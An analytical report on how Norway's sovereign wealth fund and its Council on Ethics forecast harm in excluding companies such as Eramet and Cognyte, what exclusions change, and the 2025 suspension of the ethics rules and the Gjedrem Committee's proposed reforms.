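The Ministry of Finance, which still made the decisions then, never ruled on the advice. In May 2012, almost 18 months after the recommendation, it asked the Council for an update because there were signs that Peru had changed its attitude towards Indigenous peoples. The ministry cited a new law on consulting them in advance and the Peruvian government's wish to consider social concerns alongside economically important extraction, according to the Council on Ethics' *Vedrørende tilrådning om utelukkelse* (2012).

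The Council replied that it assesses companies, not governments, and upheld its advice. It had a good case, because although a consultation law can help villagers who want a say about an oil well, nobody can consult people in voluntary isolation without making the contact they are trying to avoid.

The Ministry had still not decided in early 2014, when Repsol told the Council that it had agreed to sell its share in the block and that all work there had stopped. The Council then withdrew its recommendation (Council on Ethics, *Recommendation concerning Repsol S.A. and Reliance Industries Limited*, 2014). The Ministry "has taken note" of this (Council on Ethics, *Recommendations from 2010, 2012 and 2014 regarding the companies Repsol S.A*), and it published no verdict on the original advice. At the end of 2013 the fund still owned about 3.1 billion kroner of shares in the two companies.

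The delay had much the same effect as a refusal, but without reasons that anyone could examine. The outcome did not settle who had been right, because by 2014 no new information had emerged about whether anyone lived in isolation in block 39.

In May 2011 the Council also recommended excluding four Korean and Indian companies involved in an 800 km gas pipeline across Myanmar, because building it would carry an unacceptable risk of serious and systematic human rights violations. It withdrew the recommendation in September 2013, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Recommendations from 2011, 2012 and 2013 concerning the companies POSCO Daewoo International*.

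### Eramet and the nickel mine

The Council next used the argument about isolated people at length against Eramet, this time with better evidence. Eramet operates a nickel mine on the Indonesian island of Halmahera and indirectly owns 38.7 percent of the mine. A Chinese group and an Indonesian state company own the rest. The mine opened in 2019 with an expected life of 25 years, inside a 450 km² concession that is mostly intact rainforest. By January 2025 its operators had developed 27 km² and replanted 0.5 km², according to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Eramet SA from investment* (2025).

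The Council expected harm to the forest and to the O'Hongana Manyawa, or Forest Tobelo, a people who live only on Halmahera. About 500 of the roughly 3,500 are thought to live in isolation. Many of the others came into contact with missionaries and officials between the 1970s and the 1990s. No overall figures exist for how many then died of disease, but in one small area an estimated 50 to 60 died within two months. The mine threatens the isolated groups by shrinking the forest they live from, which also makes them more likely to meet outsiders.

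Eramet denied that any isolated people lived in or near the concession, and cited a study the mine had commissioned in 2023. But a 2010 study for the project described small nomadic groups in the island's forests who avoided other inhabitants, and another from 2013 found that the territories of some uncontacted groups overlapped with the concession. The campaign group Survival International had mapped more than 40 sightings since the mining company became active in the area.

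The disagreement was partly about which groups counted as isolated. The 2023 study found two nomadic groups with a camp inside the concession, but both had already had contact with outsiders. It placed another 20 to 30 families about 10 km beyond the eastern boundary. Survival International believes this last group has several hundred members, many of them uncontacted, and also uses land inside the concession. The Council gave more weight to the older studies and added that the mine would affect isolated groups even if they stayed outside the concession.

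Eramet had plans to limit the damage, including no-mining zones and a promise of a net gain for biodiversity. The Council was not persuaded, because these measures were still being planned more than five years after mining began and because it could not see how clearing such valuable forest would increase biodiversity. Eramet had also given the Council only limited time to read key documents and had not let it keep copies. The mine's operator had promised to meet a responsible-mining standard that rules out new mines where people live in voluntary isolation, so it could comply only if no such people lived there.

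The "decisive factor" was that clearing would increase substantially in the years ahead, though the Council did not estimate by how much. A 2009 study had put the total at 42 km², excluding storage sites and dams, but Eramet called that study outdated. The forecast was therefore less exact than the one for the Amazon mine. The Council did know that the harm would grow and roughly where it would happen, and five years of clearing on the same site was evidence that the company would continue.

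Norges Bank announced the exclusion on 11 September 2025, as the Council on Ethics notes. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Decision on exclusion* says the Bank had not checked every aspect of the recommendation itself, but found it sufficiently substantiated and did not consider other measures appropriate. At about the same time, Indonesian authorities revealed that the mine had been working 148 hectares of state forest without a licence, according to Mongabay's *Norway fund drops Eramet over Indonesia mine threatening forests, Indigenous tribe* (2025). That finding played no part in the Council's advice from March.

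Several differences could explain why the Bank excluded Eramet only four months after deciding not to exclude South32. In Indonesia, human lives were at risk, the clearing was under way and Eramet ran the mine itself. The fund's stake in Eramet was also much smaller, at 134 million kroner compared with about 2 billion in South32. There are too few cases to tell whether the size of the stake affected the decisions.

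### Surveillance software

In the mining cases, the joint ventures would cause the harm themselves. Makers of surveillance technology would contribute to harm less directly, because a government would have to decide to misuse what they sell.

Cognyte is an Israeli company whose software helps police forces and security services collect and analyse information about people. It says it has more than 1,000 customers in over 100 countries, and most of its revenue comes from governments. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022) warned that the company's products could help states abduct and torture people, including members of sexual minorities. Cognyte adapted its software to each customer, trained the users and maintained the systems.

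Most of the evidence was about Verint, the company that Cognyte had belonged to until 2021:

- In South Sudan, Amnesty International reported that a telecoms company had paid Verint at least 762,236 dollars between 2015 and 2017 at the authorities' request. The country's security service stood accused of arbitrary detention, torture and murder.
- In Azerbaijan, a person who had received training in Verint's products told the newspaper *Haaretz* that he had been asked how to discover people's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook.
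- In Indonesia, a source claimed that officials had used Verint's systems to build an overview of activists for gay and transgender rights.

The Council counted Verint's record against Cognyte because the new company had taken over the same business, including its staff and customers. Around 90 percent of Cognyte's revenue came from existing customers. There was also newer evidence about Cognyte itself. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that it had removed about 100 accounts that Cognyte had created to trick people, including journalists and politicians, into giving up information.

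The Council relied on inference and did not identify a particular prisoner whom a state had used the company's software to find. Proof of such a case would be hard to get, since the products are designed to work in secret. The Council reasoned that these governments abuse their critics, that they must first find those critics, and that the software makes finding them much easier. The company must have known what some of its customers were like, so the misuse was foreseeable.

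Cognyte replied that its products prevent crime and terrorism, that it sold them for lawful purposes and that it could not fully protect itself against misuse. The Council saw no contradiction between a product having a good purpose and a government using it for serious abuse. It faulted Cognyte for giving "only superficial answers" about how it would avoid involvement in future. Norges Bank decided to exclude the company on 15 December 2022, according to *Cognyte Software Added to Norway SWF Ban List*, a notice from SWFI, an organisation that tracks state-owned funds.

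This was mainly extrapolation, but unusually, the record was largely that of the customers and a predecessor company. It also built on the Council's 2020 recommendation on the Chinese camera manufacturer Hikvision, which concluded that developing and selling surveillance equipment had enabled serious human rights violations.

The Council judged one company with a long list of troubling customers and did not extend its reasoning to the whole industry. In August 2021 a group of UN experts had called for a worldwide halt to sales of surveillance technology until there were proper rules, but the Council took no position on their proposal.

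### Phone networks and online hatred

In 2023 Norges Bank placed two companies under observation because they were partners of a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar. The fear was that the authorities could use surveillance of the phone network to commit serious human rights abuses. UN reports of the armed forces' abuses against civilians provided much of the background to the case, according to the Council on Ethics' *The work under the various criteria*, part of its annual report for 2024.

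The two companies contributed as partners, by helping to run a business that the state could exploit. That is a weaker connection than designing software for the state's security service. Being under observation also gave them time to change the arrangement, and they have since done so. The Council on Ethics reported on this to the Bank in December 2025 and planned to continue the dialogue in 2026, so the case remained open.

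Violence that follows online hate speech is even harder to attribute to a company. Some users write the posts, the platform hosts or spreads them, and other people carry out the attacks. Unlike Cognyte, a platform does not negotiate a contract with each user or train anyone to find victims.

In its review of 2015 to 2025, the Council on Ethics lists "serious violence resulting from online hate speech" among the issues it considered under the human rights criterion. The Council evidently thought the criterion could cover such violence, but it does not name a company, describe the evidence or an outcome, or say how closely it thought the platform was connected to the violence. The case is therefore a much weaker precedent than Cognyte.

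### When the past is the evidence

In most labour cases, the Council can predict future harm with little speculation because people have already been harmed. It mainly has to judge whether management will stop the harmful practices.

The Council on Ethics says it has to be more speculative in the Gulf states and China, where it can't send inspectors and relies partly on the general risk in the country and industry. In 2025, for example, it examined delivery platforms in the Gulf whose couriers work for staffing agencies. Many of the couriers had paid high recruitment fees and no longer had their identity documents. If such practices are common among a country's staffing agencies, another platform that hires through them probably has the same problem. This inference is still an extrapolation, but it is based partly on other companies' records.

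A company's record can also be poor evidence of what it will do next. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to place Eni SpA under observation* (2016) was about alleged bribery by the Italian oil company in Algeria in 2010 and Nigeria in 2011. Eni had improved its anti-corruption programme since 2009, and the Council recommended monitoring the company instead of selling the shares. Italian courts later acquitted Eni in both cases. The forecast for the Amazon mine was far more certain, even though the damage had not begun, because a published plan to clear a forest is better evidence of what a company will do next year than a disputed bribe from five years ago.

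### How bold were the forecasts?

All of these forecasts relied on a known way of causing harm. Mining destroys forest, a cold can kill people without immunity, and a security service can use a phone number to find a dissident. Similar harm had also happened before, at the same company or elsewhere. The Council could cite death rates from earlier contacts in Brazil and studies of how slowly cleared rainforest recovers.

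The Council was more flexible about identifying the victims. It had a map of the plateaus in the Amazon and of the block in Peru, though it could not be sure that anyone was in the Peruvian block to be harmed. For Cognyte it could identify only types of victim in many countries, such as journalists and gay people. The fund still excluded Cognyte, so the Council does not have to know who will suffer or where. But the Council had named several of the governments it was worried about.

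Greenhouse gas emissions are a stronger counterexample. They add to harm all over the world, much of it in the future, and nobody can trace a particular flood to one company. The fund has still excluded four companies under the climate criterion, according to the Council on Ethics. But the criterion is about the emissions themselves, which are already happening and can be measured by companies, so the Council didn't have to predict who would be harmed.

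The rule on selling military equipment to certain heavily sanctioned states is similar. In 2024 the fund excluded a Chinese company that supplied engines for Russian and Belarusian military vehicles. The Council on Ethics says it does not have to assess how a buyer uses the equipment, or even assume that the buyer will use it, because the sale itself violates the guidelines. In both examples, politicians had already decided that an activity was unacceptable, so the Council did not have to predict whether it would lead to harm.

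Some people fear that frontier AI could cause a kind of harm that has never occurred before, and none of these cases involved such a harm. The precautionary argument in the Repsol case came closest, because the Council was willing to act without proof that there was anyone to harm. But the Council still knew from experience what would happen to any people who were there.

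## What do exclusions change?

The fund excludes companies to avoid complicity in what they do. By that measure, an exclusion works as soon as the fund has sold its shares, even if the company carries on as before. Supporters often claim that exclusions do more than this. ICAN (2026), the campaign against nuclear weapons, told the Gjedrem Committee that the fund's ethical work had helped to dismantle production lines for inhumane weapons and reduce human rights violations. Some companies have given up the activity that got them excluded, but there is little evidence that they did so because of the fund.

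### How many companies come back?

According to the Council on Ethics, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice between 2015 and 2025. It readmitted 20 companies in the same period, but some of them had been excluded long before 2015, so dividing 20 by 88 would not give a success rate.

*The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) covers all 189 companies that the Norwegian oil fund excluded between 2005 and 2021. The fund later readmitted 26 of them, or 14 percent. Companies excluded for their conduct were more likely to be readmitted than those excluded for their products, probably because it is easier to stop using child labour than to leave the coal business.

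The Council doesn't have to find out why the grounds for exclusion have disappeared before it recommends readmission. The Chinese vehicle manufacturer Dongfeng, which had supplied military equipment to Myanmar, came off the list in 2014 because the sanctions on Myanmar had ended, although the company itself had changed nothing.

Walmart did change. The fund excluded it in 2006 over child labour in its supply chain, obstruction of unions and other labour abuses, and readmitted it after it had settled lawsuits and begun auditing its suppliers. But in January 2005, well over a year before the exclusion, Walmart was already taking out full-page newspaper advertisements to answer its critics. Berle and colleagues point out that it may have started the audits because it feared consumer boycotts.

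According to the Norwegian government, Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems gave up cluster munitions but stayed on the exclusion list because of nuclear weapons. The prospect of readmission can't have been much of an incentive for them.

### Why three companies gave up cluster munitions

The Norwegian government's *Cluster weapons manufacturer excluded from the Government Pension Fund* records that the Ministry of Finance ordered Textron's exclusion in October 2008. Textron kept making its cluster bomb for almost eight more years. In an August 2016 filing, it told the US securities regulator that it would stop "in light of reduced orders". Foreign sales needed approval from the US government and Congress, and Textron explained in the filing that the political environment had made this approval hard to get.

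The timing supports that explanation. In May 2016 the US government had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after human rights organisations reported that Saudi-led forces were using them in Yemen. Textron never accepted that the weapon was unethical. Its spokesman called it "smart" and "reliable" and said it complied with US law, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*.

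Textron still had investors. PAX found that 49 financial institutions had invested nearly 12.5 billion dollars in the company between June 2012 and April 2016.

Campaigners may still deserve some of the credit, since the reports from Yemen helped make the sales politically difficult. If so, they succeeded by influencing the US government, and Textron would probably have made the same decision even if the Norwegian fund had kept its shares. Textron delivered its last cluster bombs in 2017, although Stop Explosive Investments found that it still had contracts in 2018 to support American and Indian stockpiles. Textron was still on the fund's exclusion list at the end of 2025.

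The case for investor pressure is stronger with Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms manufacturers. The fund excluded it in 2002, before the ethical guidelines existed, because it made antipersonnel mines and an advisory commission thought the investment could breach Norway's obligations under the landmine treaty. In November 2015 the company declared that it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines or cluster munitions. Its chief executive wrote to campaigners that investors had often asked about this, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*.

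Singapore had not joined either of the treaties banning these weapons, so no treaty obliged the company to stop. But the letter better explains why the company made a statement than why it ended production, which it may have done earlier for commercial reasons. Even if investors did cause the change, the Norwegian fund was only one of many and had sold its shares 13 years before.

The Council on Ethics asked Singapore Technologies Engineering whether the declaration covered all its subsidiaries. The company confirmed by email on 1 December 2015 that it did, and three weeks later the Council recommended readmission in a text of barely two pages (Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Singapore Technologies Engineering Ltd* (2015)). Norges Bank agreed in September 2016.

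The South Korean conglomerate Hanwha got off the list another way, by selling its cluster munitions business. In July 2020 it announced that it would move the business into a separate company, a step it expected to resolve "uncertainties regarding global safety and environmental standards", according to Hwang, in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*. It then sold 78 percent of the new company for 7.8 billion won to a firm set up mainly by the employees who were moving there. The employees would also receive the remaining shares, according to Park, in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*. Asia Economy's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reports that Hanwha sold because the business was hurting its other sales abroad.

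In 2021, after Hanwha's cluster munitions business had changed owners but had not closed, the Council recommended revoking the company's exclusion. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid complicity, because the fund could now own shares in Hanwha without owning part of that business.

### What happens to the share price?

Several economists have used the fund's exclusions to test whether selling shares for ethical reasons hurts a company's share price. The fund normally sells before it announces an exclusion, so researchers can separate the effect of the sale from the effect of the news. In an event study, they estimate how the share price would have moved given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the event.

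*Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) studies the fund's announcements up to mid-2016. From two days before an exclusion was announced to the day itself, excluded companies' shares fell by an average of 1.10 percent more than expected, or about 65 million dollars per company. After five days the loss had reached 1.75 percent, or 185 million dollars. The loss disappeared within two working weeks. Announcements that a company could return to the fund had no measurable effect.

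Later studies, which Berle and colleagues summarise alongside their own, also found small effects:

| Study | Announcements | Days around the announcement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atta-Darkua (2022) | 2004–2017 | 1 before to 5 after | −1.72% |
| Ayoubi and Enjolras (2020) | 2006–2018 | 1 before to 1 after | −0.99% |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2024) | 2004–2021, including observations | 1 before to 1 after | −0.20% |
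| Berle and colleagues (2025) | 2005–2021 | 1 before to 5 after | Not statistically significant |

Berle and colleagues also looked at the 40 trading days before the announcement, when the fund was usually selling. They found no lasting fall then either, even though the fund owned an average of 1.5 percent of each company it invested in.

Atta-Darkua's explanation is that investors who care less about ethics buy the shares. After an exclusion, pension funds and endowments reduced their holdings, while index funds and funds that seek high dividends increased theirs. The initial fall was about the same size whether or not the authorities followed the Council's published advice, and it didn't depend on whether the fund had owned the shares. This suggests that investors reacted more to the published reasons than to the sale.

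However, Berle and colleagues found that excluded companies' shares earned about 5 percent a year more than their risk would predict. If investors demand that much extra to hold them, exclusion could make raising money considerably more expensive for a company. For companies the fund later readmitted, the extra return fell from 5.6 percent a year to about zero.

But the shares had earned a similar premium in the two years before the fund excluded them, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Berle and colleagues found no evidence that the fund caused the premium. A more likely explanation is that the Council tends to pick companies that many investors already avoid. Few companies change, which is another reason to doubt that exclusion costs them 5 percent a year.

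### Why selling barely affects the cost of capital

When ethical investors sell a company's shares, the price has to fall a little to attract other buyers, who then get a higher expected return. This raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand for financing it. New projects then have to earn more, so the company should invest less. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) accept this reasoning in *The Impact of Impact Investing* but calculate that the effect is tiny.

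Their model has two groups of investors, one of which refuses to hold "dirty" shares. Everyone wants high returns and low risk. In a 2023 presentation of the model, Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the increase in dirty companies' cost of capital, relative to that of other companies, as:

$$\Delta \approx MRP \times V_D \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2)$$

- $MRP$ is the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset, about 6 percent a year.
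- $V_D$ is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value.
- $\gamma$ is the share of all wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold them.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares.

The correlation matters most. If the two kinds of share always rose and fell together ($\rho = 1$), other investors could swap one for the other without taking any extra risk, and would need no lower price to do it. In the American data the correlation was 0.93. Dirty companies made up 27 percent of the market, and ethical investors held about 2 percent of the money:

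$$6\% \times 0.27 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times (1-0.93^2) \approx 0.004\%$$

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that exclusion by ethical investors raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised a billion dollars would pay about 44,000 dollars more a year. If ethical investors held 33 percent of the money, the highest estimate they found, the increase would be only about 0.11 percentage points. They conclude that ethical investors would need to control more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

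The Norwegian fund has even less influence by itself. It owns 1.5 percent of all shares, so if it alone excluded companies that made up 1 percent of the market, the formula would give an effect of less than a tenth of a basis point. This assumes that the excluded shares are as volatile as the market but move independently of it, which makes them as hard to replace as possible.

The model assumes that other investors will buy whatever ethical investors sell if the price is low enough. That is realistic for large listed companies, but less so for a small manufacturer that depends on a few banks, because being refused a new loan could stop a project. The fund, however, mostly buys existing shares in listed companies. Berk and van Binsbergen think an investor who wants to change such companies should buy more shares and use the votes.

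### Stigma, imitation and dialogue

Exclusion might still work by embarrassing a company. *Are exclusions by large public investors effective* (Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin) studied 156 companies that the fund had excluded and found that their carbon emissions fell relative to their size, their social and environmental ratings improved, and they spent more on investment and research. The paper concludes that exclusion pushes companies to behave more responsibly.

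That is the best evidence of an effect on behaviour, but it has two weaknesses. Coal is the largest single reason for exclusion, and many power companies were moving away from coal anyway. The changes were also larger after 2015, which is what a general shift in climate policy would produce. The estimates are adjusted for differences between industries, but that may not capture the pressure on the heaviest coal users. Lower emissions are also little evidence of whether a company excluded for forced labour has stopped using it.

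The evidence that other investors copy the fund is clearer, at least in Norway. Berle and colleagues report that all the larger Norwegian banks and pension funds follow its exclusions. Equinor Asset Management (2025), which belongs to Norway's state-controlled oil company, gives "NBIM exclusion list" as its reason for excluding dozens of companies. NBIM is the fund's manager.

The copying goes in both directions. The Norwegian pension company KLP excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in December 2001, before the fund did, but readmitted it in response to the fund's decision in 2016. Outside Norway, the fund's influence is harder to measure. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* describes the guidelines as a guide for hundreds of other investors, but many large banks with similar criteria exclude different companies.

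The argument about the cost of capital remains weak even if other investors copy the fund's exclusions. If investors with ten times the fund's holdings took part in the exclusion in the earlier example, the company's cost of capital would rise by about one basis point. Imitation probably matters more because many investors then ask the company the same question, as they did with Singapore Technologies Engineering.

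The fund may have the most influence on a company before excluding it, when the company can still avoid exclusion by changing. The Council on Ethics contacted about 60 companies a year between 2015 and 2025 and met about 125 in total. It reports that some companies made concrete improvements in their factories after it investigated working conditions and discussed the findings with them.

This evidence comes from the Council itself, and nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that it never contacted. But companies that reform in time never appear on the exclusion list. The 14 percent that returned are therefore a share of only those companies that had not changed enough when the Council first approached them. The figure does not measure how many others the threat of exclusion persuaded to change.

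## Why was the standard suspended in 2025, and what may replace it?

In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, because Israeli forces used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian homes. Ten weeks later, parliament stopped the Council on Ethics from recommending further exclusions. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the reasoning about Caterpillar could lead the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies, several of which also develop frontier AI.

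### From Gaza to Caterpillar

The fund's Israeli investments became a major issue in Norway's 2025 election campaign. In August the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the fund had invested millions in a company that maintains warplanes used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, 2026). On 5 August the Ministry of Finance told Norges Bank and the Council to assess the fund's Israeli investments by 20 August (European Pensions, *Norway urges GPFG to review Israeli investments*, 2025). The Red Party demanded an extraordinary sitting of parliament. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left, promised not to negotiate a budget with Labour until the fund had divested from a number of companies.

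On 25 August the fund announced that it was excluding Caterpillar and five Israeli banks under the criterion on violations of individuals' rights in war or conflict. The Council found that the banks provided financial services that builders needed to work in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. This was a fairly close connection by the Mestad Committee's standards for project loans.

Caterpillar was a harder case, since bulldozers are ordinary construction machines and the company does not control how an army uses them. The Council concluded that Israel was using them for extensive, unlawful destruction of Palestinian property, that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this, and that deliveries were about to resume. Because the violations were serious and easy to foresee, a weaker connection between the company and them could be enough for exclusion. The conduct-based criteria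 set no minimum share of revenue, so Caterpillar could be excluded even though sales to Israel were a small part of its business.

The US State Department declared itself "very troubled" by the exclusion.

### A "template" for technology companies

Stoltenberg said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) that the Caterpillar case risked setting a "template" for other companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, also work for the Israeli government. If selling bulldozers that an army misuses counts as contributing to abuses, selling computing services might too.

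Stoltenberg said openly that Norway suspended the rules to avoid having to sell those three companies, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for NRK, quotes him as saying that such sales would conflict with the fund's purpose of being a broad global index fund. He made the same point about "the world's largest companies" in the mandate he gave the Gjedrem Committee.

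At the end of June 2025, the fund's shares in the three companies were worth $103 billion, or about 5 percent of the fund, according to GlobalCapital. The $230 billion in Bloomberg's headline would be about 11 percent of the fund. By October 2026, the fund's five largest holdings, all technology companies, made up 10 percent of its portfolio, according to *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?* (Yttredal, 2026), an interview in *Klassekampen*.

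Exclusions on this scale would affect the fund far more than any before. If the fund sold its five largest holdings and they then earned five percentage points more in a year than their replacements, it would miss out on about 0.5 percent of its value, or 110 billion kroner at its present size. It would gain the same amount if they earned five points less. The sale would therefore be a large bet against a few companies, which an index fund tries to avoid.

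The same companies are central to AI. Alphabet develops the Gemini models, while Microsoft and Amazon are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the government feared future exclusions over the ethical problems of social media and AI. This is a guess about motives, since Stoltenberg himself cited the companies' work for Israel. But a rule that keeps these companies in the fund would also protect them from exclusion over AI.

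### Were the technology shares in danger?

Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest after eleven years, thinks the government feared something that would not have happened. The decision "had no root in reality", she said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025).

She told Yttredal that the big technology companies are careful to stay far from international crimes. Even if the Council had recommended excluding Microsoft, she expects that Norges Bank would have refused, to preserve the character of the fund. She cites as a precedent PetroChina, a Chinese oil company that the Council wanted to exclude over corruption. After two rounds, that case ended in active ownership.

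Hellestveit is right that nobody could have forced the fund to sell. Under the old guidelines, a company "may be excluded" for its conduct, so exclusion was optional, and the Bank had declined to exclude Rio Tinto and South32 in May 2025. But three months later the Bank excluded Caterpillar, a large American company with a generic product. If the Bank had refused to exclude Microsoft, the Council would still have published its reasons, and the Bank would have had to defend owning a company that Norway's official ethics advisers had linked to grave abuses. Stoltenberg had good reason to worry about that, though it is a different problem from a forced sale.

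It also doesn't explain why the government stopped every kind of exclusion. The government could have proposed a special procedure for the largest companies and let the Council continue reviewing cases such as factories that keep workers' passports and mines that clear rainforest.

Stoltenberg and Hellestveit also disagree about proportion. He objects to excluding a large company over a very small part of its business. She replies that moral judgements are usually about a small part of a life or a business, and that nobody excuses a rapist because he did it only once. Her comparison works for blame, but the fund does not exclude companies to punish them. The Graver Committee thought it mattered how central the wrongdoing was to a company's business, which gives Stoltenberg some support. But a small part of a huge company can still do enormous harm, so revenue is a poor measure of how serious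 a violation is.

### The interim guidelines

On 4 November 2025 parliament approved the government's proposal by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted with Labour. Labour's usual partners on the left were furious. Bergstø called Labour's approach "a betrayal", according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

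The interim guidelines followed three days later. They keep the criteria, and the Council has kept its threshold, but they bar the Council from recommending exclusion or observation and from publishing its risk assessments. Companies the fund had already excluded stay excluded unless the Bank readmits them.

The purpose of the rules has also changed. The 2022 guidelines aimed to avoid investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) aim "to identify" such companies. If the Council identifies a company and the Bank keeps the shares indefinitely, the fund has met the new purpose but not the old one.

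The suspension did not lead the fund to reinvest in the Israeli companies it had divested from, and it now owns shares in fewer Israeli companies than in the summer of 2025. Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red Party complained that the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as much in value as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026, but Wergeland and Lydersen attribute this to rising share prices.

### What the Gjedrem Committee proposes

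The government asked the Gjedrem Committee to consider what it called Norway's most serious security situation since the Second World War. The mandate also mentions increasingly complex supply chains and a blurred line between military and civilian technology, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. The committee's nine members delivered a 430-page report, *Responsible Financial Management*, on 15 October 2026.

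Apart from the exception for some makers of nuclear weapons, the committee's main proposals are about who decides and what happens first. "Unacceptable risk" survives as the threshold:

| | Until November 2025 | Interim guidelines | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for conduct | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable risk |
| The Council's task | Assess the risk and recommend exclusion or observation | Assess the risk | Assess the risk |
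| Norges Bank's options | Exclusion, observation or active ownership | Active ownership, or a sale as part of ordinary management | Normally active ownership first, then exclusion if it fails |
| What the public sees | The Council's advice and the Bank's decision | Neither the Council's assessment nor the Bank's response, as a rule | Exclusions and the reasons for them |

The committee wants the Council to remain professionally independent. According to NHH, it also wants the Bank to plan for conflicts that turn into wars and rehearse its response, so that it can act quickly.

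Active ownership was already the preferred measure on paper but was rarely used. Between 2015 and 2025 the Bank responded to the Council's advice with 88 exclusions, 23 observations and only ten decisions to rely on engagement. The committee would make engagement the normal response and exclusion the fallback.

This order makes sense if the aim is to reduce harm, because selling shares barely affects a company's cost of capital, while an owner can at least ask questions and vote. The order fits less well with the Graver Committee's view that exclusion is meant to avoid complicity. A fund that talks to a company for years keeps earning money from it, and if the talks fail, the fund has been complicit throughout. Much would depend on how long the Bank waits before it gives up, and for the Amazon mine it has planned for five to ten years.

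When Gjedrem presented the report, he insisted that the fund "is not, has not been and shall not be" a fund for exerting influence. He presumably meant political influence, because active ownership means trying to influence companies, and his committee wants more of it.

### Generic products, size and retaliation

Three of the proposals could have changed the outcome for Caterpillar and would make it harder to exclude a large technology company. Roger Schjerva, who works for the public affairs firm Rud Pedersen, describes them critically in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?", 2026).

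One is about generic products, which a company sells to all kinds of customers. Selling them would normally not be grounds for exclusion, even if a customer used them for grave abuses. Bulldozers are one example, and standard cloud storage may be another. The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, perhaps for a company that adapts its product to the abuse or keeps selling after clear warnings. Without such exceptions, the rule would undo much of the Mestad Committee's sliding scale.

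Norges Bank would also have to consider whether an exclusion leaves the fund broad, global and diversified. Schjerva calls this "too big to exclude". The more powerful a company becomes, the harder it is for the fund to use exclusion, its strongest ethical measure, against it. The committee sets no size threshold for this consideration. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had already criticised the suspension on the grounds that a large enough company would be safe "regardless of its conduct".

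It is reasonable to argue that a company's size should count, because the fund also has a duty to earn money for future generations. Giving up 5 percent of the portfolio costs them more, or at least exposes them to more risk, than giving up a small mining company. Tveitdal reports that the committee would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases for this kind of reason. But a company's size doesn't make the fund any less complicit. In such a case, it would be honest to conclude that the risk is unacceptable and that the fund has kept the shares because selling is too expensive. If the Council's assessment stays secret, the public may never learn this.

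The last proposal is harder to defend. The committee points out that exclusions can provoke foreign governments and, at worst, threaten the fund's access to markets, citing the American reaction to Caterpillar's exclusion. Schjerva calls this "the Trump consideration". Under the proposal, a threat of tariffs or visa restrictions could protect a company even if the foreign government never carried it out, as long as Norges Bank found it credible. American companies would gain more protection than those from small countries.

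The Bank can't sensibly ignore a real danger to the fund's access to the American market, where it holds more than half of its shares by value. But letting such threats decide individual cases would give powerful governments a reason to make more of them. It would also weaken the claim that the fund's ethics are separate from Norwegian foreign policy, which is one of the things the government wants to protect.

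### Reform or retreat?

The government argues that the fund has outgrown its old rules. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of the central government budget and is much more visible than in 2004. Other states may see its decisions as Norwegian foreign policy and react to them, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). An exclusion can also be a heavy burden for a company, so the committee wants Norges Bank to be very careful about how it announces one. Another advantage of the proposed system is that a single body would weigh ethics against returns and be accountable for the result.

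Council on Ethics chair Svein Richard Brandtzæg agreed that geopolitical developments justify a review, and he expected the main issue to be where a company's "contribution" begins and ends.

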